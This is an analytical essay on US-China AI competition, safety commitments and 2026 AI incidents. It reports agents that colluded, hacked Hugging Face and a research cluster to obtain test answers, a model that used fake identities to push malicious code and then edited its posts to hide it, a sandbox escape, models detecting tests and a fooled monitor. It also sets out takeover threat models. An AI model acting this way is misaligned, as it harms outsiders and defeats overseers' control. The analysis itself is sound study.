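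The two countries' AI systems may not be equally safe either. A laggard might have to skip tests to deploy first. Suppose its rushed system has a 30% chance of working, while its rival's has a 50% chance. The laggard should then wait if the loss from disaster is above 100. In this case, a larger potential loss does give it more reason to wait, because rushing makes disaster more likely.

Tan considers the opposite case, in which each country thinks its own AI is safer, though at least one must be wrong. If a country puts its own chance of success at 60% and its rival's at 50%, a possible loss of 200 adds 20 to the gain from going first, and a loss of 2,000 adds 200. Tan calls this a "saviour premium", and it makes fear of disaster a reason to race. Tan notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified competing on the grounds that their rivals would be worse stewards of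 AI.

A shared danger can still encourage some cooperation between racing countries. In Tan's model, the country that comes second benefits if the winner's AI is safer, and it benefits more when the possible disaster is larger. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that no state gains if a rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has reason to share ways of keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

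### Would the rival really go ahead?

Tan's calculation compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy first, but leaves out the possibility that neither deploys. In the example with a possible loss of 200, each country would get zero if both held off, which is much better than −60. Tan excludes this outcome by assuming that the rival will accelerate once the race has begun.

The shared cost also cancels out in the RAND model when the rival is certain to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues therefore agree with Tan about what a country should do if it is sure that its rival will race. They disagree about whether it should be sure, because Abraham and colleagues treat racing as the rival's choice, which a large enough danger could change.

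Tan says the difference arises because the RAND model describes the time before a race begins. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that a shared danger can also restrain rivals during a race. They model two AI firms, though they think their results might apply to the United States and China. Each firm can see what the other is doing and change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and if the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

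The outcome depends on how large the risk is. Take the growth rates from one of their illustrations, in which safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and assume a constant risk whenever AI is ahead of safety. Consider a period in which two racing firms would multiply their profits by 2.7:

- If the chance of disaster in that period is below 39%, the firms can't keep to a safe pace permanently.
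- Between 39% and 63%, they might keep racing or settle at a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 63%, constant racing is no longer stable, but a safe pace is.

When the risk is highest, the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The rival's AI isn't yet capable enough to be dangerous, so both firms are safe until the rival catches up. That period of safety is worth more to the leader than the ground it loses. A country that waits in Tan's model gets no such period of safety, because its rival can deploy a dangerous AI immediately.

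Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that hides its progress can build a lead before the other responds. When the risk is moderate, the firms keep to a safe pace only if they discover each other's progress quickly enough. In the same economists' *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk each want to stop only if the other stops. If they can't observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will give up first.

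The most important difference is what happens to a country that falls behind. Tan's race ends when one country deploys AGI, and the other gets little or nothing. Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish line, so a firm that slows down can catch up later. Their assumption fits the present better, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier and nuclear weapons make total defeat unlikely for either country. Tan's assumption would fit better if one government thought the other was weeks away from a decisive strategic advantage. A shared danger could therefore slow the race for years but fail to prevent a rush once one country seems close to that advantage.

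Tan also expects a sprint if a lagging country learns that its rival is about to finish, and proposes making defeat less bad for the loser. In the example with a possible loss of 200, the loser would have to get about 48% of the prize for the countries to wait until deployment benefited them jointly. Tan also proposes a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys AI without a safety certificate. Removing the suicide region would take a deposit of twice the loss from disaster, which Tan accepts is impossible for a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit could still help within one country, but no authority could easily collect it from Washington or Beijing.

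### Would a smaller disaster change leaders' minds?

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race on its own, although many people expect one to frighten governments into cooperating. Tan's examples include a trading program that sets off a global financial crash and a program that cuts power to hospitals while balancing an electricity grid. Such disasters would convince leaders that losing control could do great harm, but both countries would share that harm, so it cancels out when each decides how fast to go. If each country also thought it was more careful than the other, both would speed up. In Tan's view, a warning shot would help only if it led governments to introduce measures such as liability or prize-sharing.

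This is too pessimistic, because an accident could change other beliefs that don't cancel out. Leaders might conclude that their own AI was less likely to work, which would make winning less attractive. An accident might also help create the common view of the danger that Abraham and colleagues argue cooperation requires. A government can't easily tell whether its rival's leaders believe a scientific paper, but if an accident cut power to hospitals, each government would know that the other had seen it.

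Roussel and colleagues model two evenly matched countries that would both race if they believed a disaster would do 1 unit of harm. If an accident convinced them that the harm would be 3 units, both would pause, but only if they trusted each other. Without trust, they would keep racing until they believed the harm would reach 8.9 units. Such a warning may therefore be most useful as an opportunity to negotiate, and the countries could easily waste it.

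Within a year of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. But the humiliation of backing down also encouraged Soviet leaders to build more missiles.

Sputnik is a less hopeful precedent. *Warning shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Americans were vaguely aware of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and of a long-range missile test in August 1957, but neither made much impression. The satellite alarmed them two months later, and the space race followed. A single event can therefore change beliefs that years of evidence have barely affected. But Sputnik was a rival's success, which gave Americans a reason to catch up, whereas an AI accident would be a failure and might give them a reason to stop.

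Whether an AI accident slowed the race would depend largely on whose AI caused it and what it did. If a Chinese system failed, American officials might blame Chinese carelessness and decide that the United States had to win. They would find that conclusion harder to reach if American systems had failed in the same way. An AI that escaped and broke into well-defended foreign networks might frighten some officials and impress others, who would want to use it as a weapon.

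The first serious incidents, in the summer of 2026, drew mixed reactions from leaders. In September, Dario Amodei proposed slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon supported the idea. But Amodei also warned of a Chinese lead that month, and Trump was still proclaiming, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

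## Has the rivalry weakened safety so far?

Fear of China has probably helped keep the United States from passing binding safety rules, and competition has led at least two American companies to make their safety promises depend on what other developers do. But companies rarely say which competitor they have in mind, and developers in both countries took costly precautions in autumn 2026. Chinese officials have named loss of control as a danger since 2024, but most Chinese developers have published little about how they test for it.

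The models of racing predict that close rivals will cut back on precautions. To check this against what companies have actually done, we need to separate two kinds of pressure. An American company might skip a test because it fears losing customers to another American company, or because it fears that China will pull ahead. A federal rule that bound all American developers equally would ease the first fear, because domestic rivals would have to obey it too, but it could make the second worse. We should therefore expect China to come up mostly in arguments against regulation, and commercial pressure to show mostly in what companies do when they are unregulated.

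### China as an argument against regulation

The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July under the title "Winning the Race", presented AI as a contest for global dominance. It told agencies to find and repeal rules that hold AI back, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend AI funding. It also recommended research into how models work and how to control them. The administration was willing to fund safety research but did not want to impose safety duties on companies.

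Some US states wanted to impose safety requirements on AI companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both build on safety frameworks that companies had written for themselves, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. California's law requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it, which had been voluntary.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge those laws in court instead. In it, he said that the United States was racing its adversaries for supremacy, and that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. The White House (2026) later proposed a national policy framework to replace the patchwork of state laws, but it was still only a proposal in July 2026.

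Trump kept to this line in September 2026, even as the heads of the leading laboratories called for slower development. Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Trump promised not to "stifle" AI. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

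This administration probably would not have regulated AI much even if China had been years behind. Competition with China may have been just the most respectable argument for a policy that had other causes. Congress has never passed a comprehensive online privacy law, and China had little to do with that. Some of the biggest personal donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political action committee, also came from people who run or invest in AI companies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

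Dario Amodei's position is better evidence that the fear itself matters. He wants Congress to pass binding safety rules, so he isn't using China as an excuse to avoid them. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He runs a company that would lose a great deal from a pause, but he also says the field should slow down, and China seems to affect how much he thinks it can.

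National security can also be a reason for more control. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, May 2026) reported that the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. The change followed Anthropic's decision to withhold from the public its Mythos model, which was extremely good at finding security flaws. The administration had promised on its first day to free AI from government constraints, but it was now considering new ones because the technology had started to look like a weapon.

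### The White House Accord

The agreement that followed in September was voluntary. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

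- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models don't break into other people's systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives the teams' and auditors' reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

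The outside check is the most valuable part, but auditors assess only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company sets that standard itself. A monitor designed to catch half of a model's attempts to break into other systems would meet the standard if it caught half. The auditors report to the company's board, which can order repairs but also has reasons to want a product released on time.

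Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. It has no penalties or limits on how fast companies develop AI, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. The signatories did accept that it may eventually make sense to write the four layers into law. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but didn't say who would sit on it.

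Domestic politics probably explains the accord better than China does. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had hacked other companies, and midterm elections were five weeks away. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. The accord was a response to public concern that didn't slow any company down. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

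### Safety promises that depend on competitors

Since 2023, Anthropic and 11 other companies have published frameworks that describe which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Two of the most important frameworks now include exceptions for competition.

OpenAI added its exception in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company "may adjust our requirements" if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce any adjustment and to stay more careful than the rival. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

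OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* argues that a rival's model without safeguards makes the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, so OpenAI's own safeguards prevent less harm. This is reasonable for misuse, since blocking instructions for making a toxin protects fewer people if another public model will provide them. But the argument is weak when applied to loss of control, because an AI that escaped from OpenAI would do no less harm if a rival's AI had also escaped.

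The clause could also lower standards across the industry. If the least careful developer drops a safeguard, its competitors can each weaken theirs and still keep the promise to be "more protective" than the worst developer, as long as they stay slightly more careful.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the original commitment to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

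Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current in December. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

The policy now separates what Anthropic promises to do on its own from what it thinks every developer should do. For example, Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate AI research, developers will probably need security at roughly level four on the five-level scale for protection against theft. Anthropic itself promises to complete ambitious research projects on security, which might or might not get it to level four.

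An appendix sets out when competition affects Anthropic's decisions. Its main commitments concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could either replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly leads | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
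| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A careless competitor is level or ahead | No specific commitment |

The first row closely resembles Armstrong's model, in which the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. The last row covers the situation in which a race would be most dangerous. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the table doesn't cover, but that leaves the decision to the company when it would lose the most by pausing.

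The old promise to stop was weaker than it looked, though. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post giving its writer's personal views, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The new policy drops the promise but adds regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, with outside review of some of them.

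### Which competitor do they mean?

Neither company's clause mentions China. OpenAI's refers to "another frontier AI developer", which could be xAI or DeepSeek, and Anthropic's refers to competitors in general. If the closest rival exerts the most pressure, these companies should worry more about each other than about any Chinese developer.

They also have investors to satisfy. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for up to $517 billion of compute in the 11 months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large needs new products to pay for them, whatever China does. OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times report that Basu describes. A product deadline could explain why they dismissed the warnings as easily as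 fear of China could.

Chinese competition can still make safeguards more expensive for American developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said it used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to help investigate because the more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work. An American developer that loses customers for this reason may decide to loosen its restrictions. In that case the commercial pressure is also the foreign pressure, so no evidence could separate the two.

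The two pressures also reinforce each other through regulation. Anthropic said it dropped its pause commitment partly because there were no effective rules, and American officials have used China to argue against such rules. If that argument helped prevent them, the rivalry with China helped weaken Anthropic's promise, even though Anthropic was mainly worried about American companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that companies, capital and countries together leave nobody able to say no. But the administration had other reasons to oppose regulation, so it's impossible to say how much the rivalry contributed.

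### China's rules on losing control

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has addressed loss of control more directly than the White House has. In September 2024 it oversaw the publication of an AI safety framework, which warned that nobody could rule out future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with people for control.

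An expanded version in September 2025 added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before doing these things. It also introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained that it was meant to protect human survival and development. A third version appeared in September 2026.

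These frameworks are guidance, so a developer that ignores them doesn't break the law. China's binding rules for public chatbots, in force since August 2023, mostly cover political content, privacy and other ordinary harms. A chatbot that refuses every forbidden political question could still use someone else's servers without permission.

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it, and users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned training data and software flaws. They are more practical than the earlier warnings about self-aware machines, because a regulator can ask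 a company to show that its agents have an off switch.

China's standards allow but do not require AI developers to commission a third-party safety assessment, while the American companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to get one. China may soon ask more of developers, because officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI.

The rivalry hasn't stopped Beijing from officially treating loss of control as a serious risk. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". But such statements are easy for a government to make, and the rivalry has affected how Chinese officials and state media receive warnings from abroad. When Anthropic called for slower development, the state newspaper Global Times attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic.

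### What Chinese developers test and publish

The published record was poor until very recently. In a discussion of Chinese companies, *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Developers published a safety report with only 3.6% of them, or about 31. Many of the other releases may have been small models or minor updates that hardly needed one, and a company can test a model without publishing the results. Even so, it would be hard to tell from 31 reports whether Chinese developers were following the CAC's guidance on loss of control.

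The low rate is weak evidence about the effects of the rivalry. Chinese companies may have skipped reports because they were hurrying to catch up with American companies, because they were competing with a dozen other Chinese developers, or because neither customers nor regulators asked for the reports. The count also begins in 2021, before the chip controls and most of the present race.

Several large Chinese developers did much more on safety in the autumn of 2026, according to Thorbecke. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model and became the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of the most serious risks. DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. Z.AI carried out security reviews before releasing GLM 5.3's parameters in stages, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed.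 A Shanghai safety laboratory tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of abilities that could lead to a loss of control.

These precautions have had mixed results. Z.AI's reviews didn't stop GLM 5.3 from reportedly turning Firefox security fixes into working attacks. An open-weight release is also much harder to correct than a closed one, because Z.AI can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. If Anthropic finds a dangerous fault in Claude, it can change or withdraw the model the same day.

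Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, to make the model less useful to criminals. This reduced the model's cyber capabilities, according to Thorbecke.

This is good evidence that a trailing developer will sometimes sacrifice performance for safety. Moonshot is competing with better-funded American companies, and Chinese developers have promoted open-weight models partly for defensive security work, so it could lose some customers by offering a model with less knowledge of hacking. Its method also suits an open-weight model, because anyone with the parameters can train the model to stop refusing requests, but teaching it missing knowledge takes more data, skill and computing time.

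But the change probably does more to prevent misuse than to prevent loss of control. A model with less knowledge of hacking has fewer ways to escape, but its goals are no better aligned.

### Safety as a selling point

Thorbecke argues that companies are starting to compete on safety. She cites the new Chinese reports and employees at Anthropic and OpenAI who reportedly worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. Beijing has its own reason to encourage the trend, since an AI that ignored its operators could also threaten the Communist Party's control.

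Amodei has described how such a competition could work. When a researcher joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few of these conversations, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", though he accepts that commercial competition also drives a "very real" race to the bottom.

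Anthropic provided a more public test on 30 November 2026, when it postponed the general release of its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said he might extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with the company's progress by January. Anthropic's shares rose, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), though investors might have been expected to punish a company for falling behind schedule.

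One rise in a share price is weak evidence, because investors may have been reacting to signs that the new model was very powerful. The delay was also modest. It applied to the general release of new models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), and a company can keep training a model and using it internally while customers wait. Six weeks is also less than half of the three- or four-month lead that American models have over Chinese ones on published scores.

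Competition over safety works best for precautions that outsiders can see, such as a long report or a postponed launch. It gives companies less reason to spend money on precautions nobody will notice, such as a slower internal experiment or a second look at a strange result. This competition is also harder to sustain when a rival is about to take the lead. If a competitor releases a stronger model before January and Amodei still isn't satisfied with Anthropic's safeguards, he will have to choose between his safety standards and his company's position, and Anthropic's policy doesn't commit him to either.

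## What counts as losing control, and what has already happened?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from American companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Nobody had told them to attack those organisations. The intrusions all ended, and the known damage was small. As far as anyone knows, no AI system has escaped human control for good. But models from both the United States and China have got around the limits of a test, and an agent on the open internet can reach computers in any country.

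### Four ways to lose control

Failures of control differ enormously in scale and in whether people can recover from them.

| What happens | What the AI must be able to do | How people could recover |
|---|---|---|
| An agent oversteps its task and people stop it | Work for hours or days without help and find gaps in security | Shut it down and repair the damage |
| An AI system keeps running outside its developer's reach | Copy itself elsewhere, buy or steal computing power, and avoid detection | Find and shut down every copy |
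| A misaligned system stays in service and shapes decisions unnoticed | Do useful work and pass its tests | Notice the pattern, replace the system and review its decisions |
| AI takes over generally | Overcome governments that are trying to stop it, and keep power stations and chip factories running | Perhaps they couldn't |

An agent that people stop at once is really a near miss, not a full loss of control.

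A frontier model would need a lot of hardware to keep running on its own. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill more than a terabyte even when compressed, and running them takes expensive chips whose owners would probably notice if they were used without permission. Moonshot can no longer control every copy of K3 because it has published the model, so control depends on whether the people running each copy can stop it.

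A misaligned system in use could be much less sophisticated. Suppose a defence ministry uses AI to summarise intelligence, and the AI exaggerates threats because people gave alarming summaries higher ratings during its training. Officials act on its summaries, and nobody shuts it down because it seems to work well. This can happen without the AI having any plan to escape, and it could happen in either country. According to CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), China's military has been looking to use language models throughout its command and intelligence systems, and such models could also help the United States analyse intelligence and plan operations.

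Testing might not reveal the fault. China requires companies to assess a chatbot's content before launch, which assumes the model behaves the same in a test as in use. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* points out that this assumption fails if a model can tell the two apart.

A general takeover would require far greater abilities. Rendall and colleagues note that AI systems can copy themselves, so they could outnumber people as well as outthink them. A takeover could also begin without an escape, if governments handed one decision after another to misaligned systems until they could no longer take those decisions back.

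### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents stuck on these tasks began looking for the answers elsewhere. They were supposed to work separately, but they left each other messages on an internal system meant for installing software. By 8 July they had reached the internet, and they guessed that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, might hold the answers.

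Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report (2026). They also took passwords and other credentials. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that they reached five customer datasets, which seemed to be related to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with its public models. The agents also used four accounts on other services, according to an earlier OpenAI statement (2026).

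Hugging Face detected the intruders, shut them out and told the police. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alarm on OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents, which had by then gained full control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two cases on 20 July and stopped the tests. It later shut down the internal research model that had done most of the damage.

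OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to stop them. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to the same test, but the people on call said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over the software system. The staff repaired it, and testing resumed two days later.

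The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most already had an answer that would have passed, but they mistakenly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. Some noticed they might be breaking the rules. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal of finding a solution.

### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident later that month. It ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5's actions came from nine of its 43 runs (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting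 incident* (2026)).

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no real-world harm. The activity began on 25 July, and security staff noticed it on 28 July and contained it within about an hour.

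The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off safeguards against hacking, so they didn't break out of anything. It hadn't told them to leave real people alone. In its technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the institute accepts that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. But agents overstepped even in some runs where they had everything they needed.

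The institute's researchers then recreated the exercise in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Poor instructions therefore can't be the whole explanation.

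Anthropic (2026) found four more incidents in its own records, all from tests that a partner connected to the internet by mistake. In the most serious, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and it used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model stopped when it identified its target as real, but it carried on in most reruns. One of the four took place in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search missed it and the company didn't find it until August.

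### Kimi K3's shortcut

In August, Frontier Security, an American firm, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had also got out of a test environment. Frontier ran the test itself, using the British institute's software, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), although The Star's *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* (2026) describes the environment as the institute's. An error in the set-up had left the internet connection open. K3 was supposed to solve a security problem, but it went online, found the published answer and copied it. It attacked nobody and did no harm beyond spoiling the test result.

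This is weak evidence that Chinese models are better behaved than American ones. K3 had no need to attack anyone, because the answer was freely available. It may also have been less able to, since a joint British and American evaluation had placed it well below the leading models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The larger number of American incidents also does not show that American models are more dangerous, because OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own records and published what they found, while the K3 case came from an outside firm.

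Frontier was more worried about K3's availability. Anyone could download K3, while the American models in these incidents were either unreleased or running with weakened safeguards.

### What if the victim had been in China?

An accident with an AI agent can look just like a deliberate attack. Hugging Face's investigators found the address of an OpenAI server in their evidence, but OpenAI didn't work out that its agents were involved until nine days after the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, its investigators could have found the same address and concluded that the United States was attacking. A hotline between the two governments would have been of little use until OpenAI knew what had happened, because American officials couldn't have explained it.

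Beijing would also have had much less reason than Hugging Face to believe that OpenAI meant no harm, because OpenAI is American and Beijing already considered its models a threat. Hugging Face's chief executive said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The safeguards on leading commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on its own computers. AI agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, an analysis that would usually take days, and Hugging Face didn't have to send the attack records, or the credentials in them, to another company. A Chinese company's decision to publish a model thus helped with the response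 to an American accident, though an attacker could have downloaded the same model just as easily. Hugging Face said this was no argument against safeguards on commercial models, and OpenAI later gave it access to models with fewer restrictions for defensive work.

According to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging Face incident* (2026), Washington and Beijing both focus more on who may have AI models than on what the models do. Controls on who gets chips or models would not have prevented these incidents, because OpenAI was entitled to have the model that attacked Hugging Face and the British institute had Anthropic's permission to test Mythos 5.

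### Early signs of takeover, or poor security?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion a "warning shot". CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) argues that the intrusion moved the danger "from theory to reality" and that failures will have far greater consequences as models improve.

The best evidence for this view is that once the agents could communicate, some stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect passwords, access and information that might be useful to the whole group. AI researchers have long worried that a system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources like these. The agents also left behind keys and code from the earlier attacks, which a different OpenAI model found on 19 July and used to regain control of the software system.

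Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks people have lumped together very different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test, Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and the British institute had done so on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*). The conditions were also unusual, because testers had told the agents to hack something and had switched off many of the safeguards that ordinary users face. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that a model had any goal beyond its assigned task or tried to evade oversight.

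Martin is probably right that ordinary precautions would have prevented most of the harm. But a lack of monitoring doesn't fully explain what happened at OpenAI, where an alarm went off in June and staff let the test continue. Monitors can also be fooled. Anthropic tested one that reads a model's reasoning to look for sabotage and reckless behaviour. It would have missed the worst of the company's four incidents because it would have accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the targets were simulated. The same weakness could let a misaligned system stay in service.

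Security determined how far the agents got, but it doesn't explain why they attacked outsiders. Better training may make such attacks less likely. When Anthropic recreated one of these situations, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. In separate cyber tests, UK AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but the rate didn't consistently rise or fall with capability. This is encouraging because it suggests that greater ability doesn't automatically make a model behave worse. However, a single lapse by a very capable model could still do more damage than several by a weaker one.

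None of these incidents came close to a takeover. OpenAI's agents got in each other's way, and the models directing them still ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could switch them off. The agents came back after the repairs of early July only because OpenAI restarted the tests. In the incident with the malicious software, Mythos 5 couldn't get the money to pay for a phone number, and an AI system trying to survive on its own would need much more money than that.

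### How likely is a takeover?

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported that month. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to exploit the grading.

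The Hugging Face intrusion fits this account well, since the agents attacked a company to meet what they thought were a grader's criteria. But it supports only the first part of the argument. For a takeover, AI systems would also have to reach a point where seizing control served their goals, and then succeed against people trying to stop them. "High risk" is also vague, since it could mean 10% to one listener and 60% to another.

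Other AI researchers have expected progress to take much longer than Christiano's three years. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, though such forecasts have shortened quickly since. The researchers surveyed were split over whether the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 10%.

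In a 2025 paper, "Against the singularity hypothesis", the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI could rapidly improve itself until it was far beyond human ability, because good ideas get harder to find and a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If he is right, people would have more time to notice and correct failures. But slow progress wouldn't rule out a takeover, particularly if governments and companies came to depend on misaligned systems.

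The 2026 incidents are good evidence that AI agents will sometimes harm outsiders to complete a task, but much weaker evidence that AI could defeat a government. It would be a far more serious sign if a system kept running after its developer tried to shut it down, or pursued a hidden goal across many unrelated tasks.

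## If one country lost control of its AI, would the other gain?

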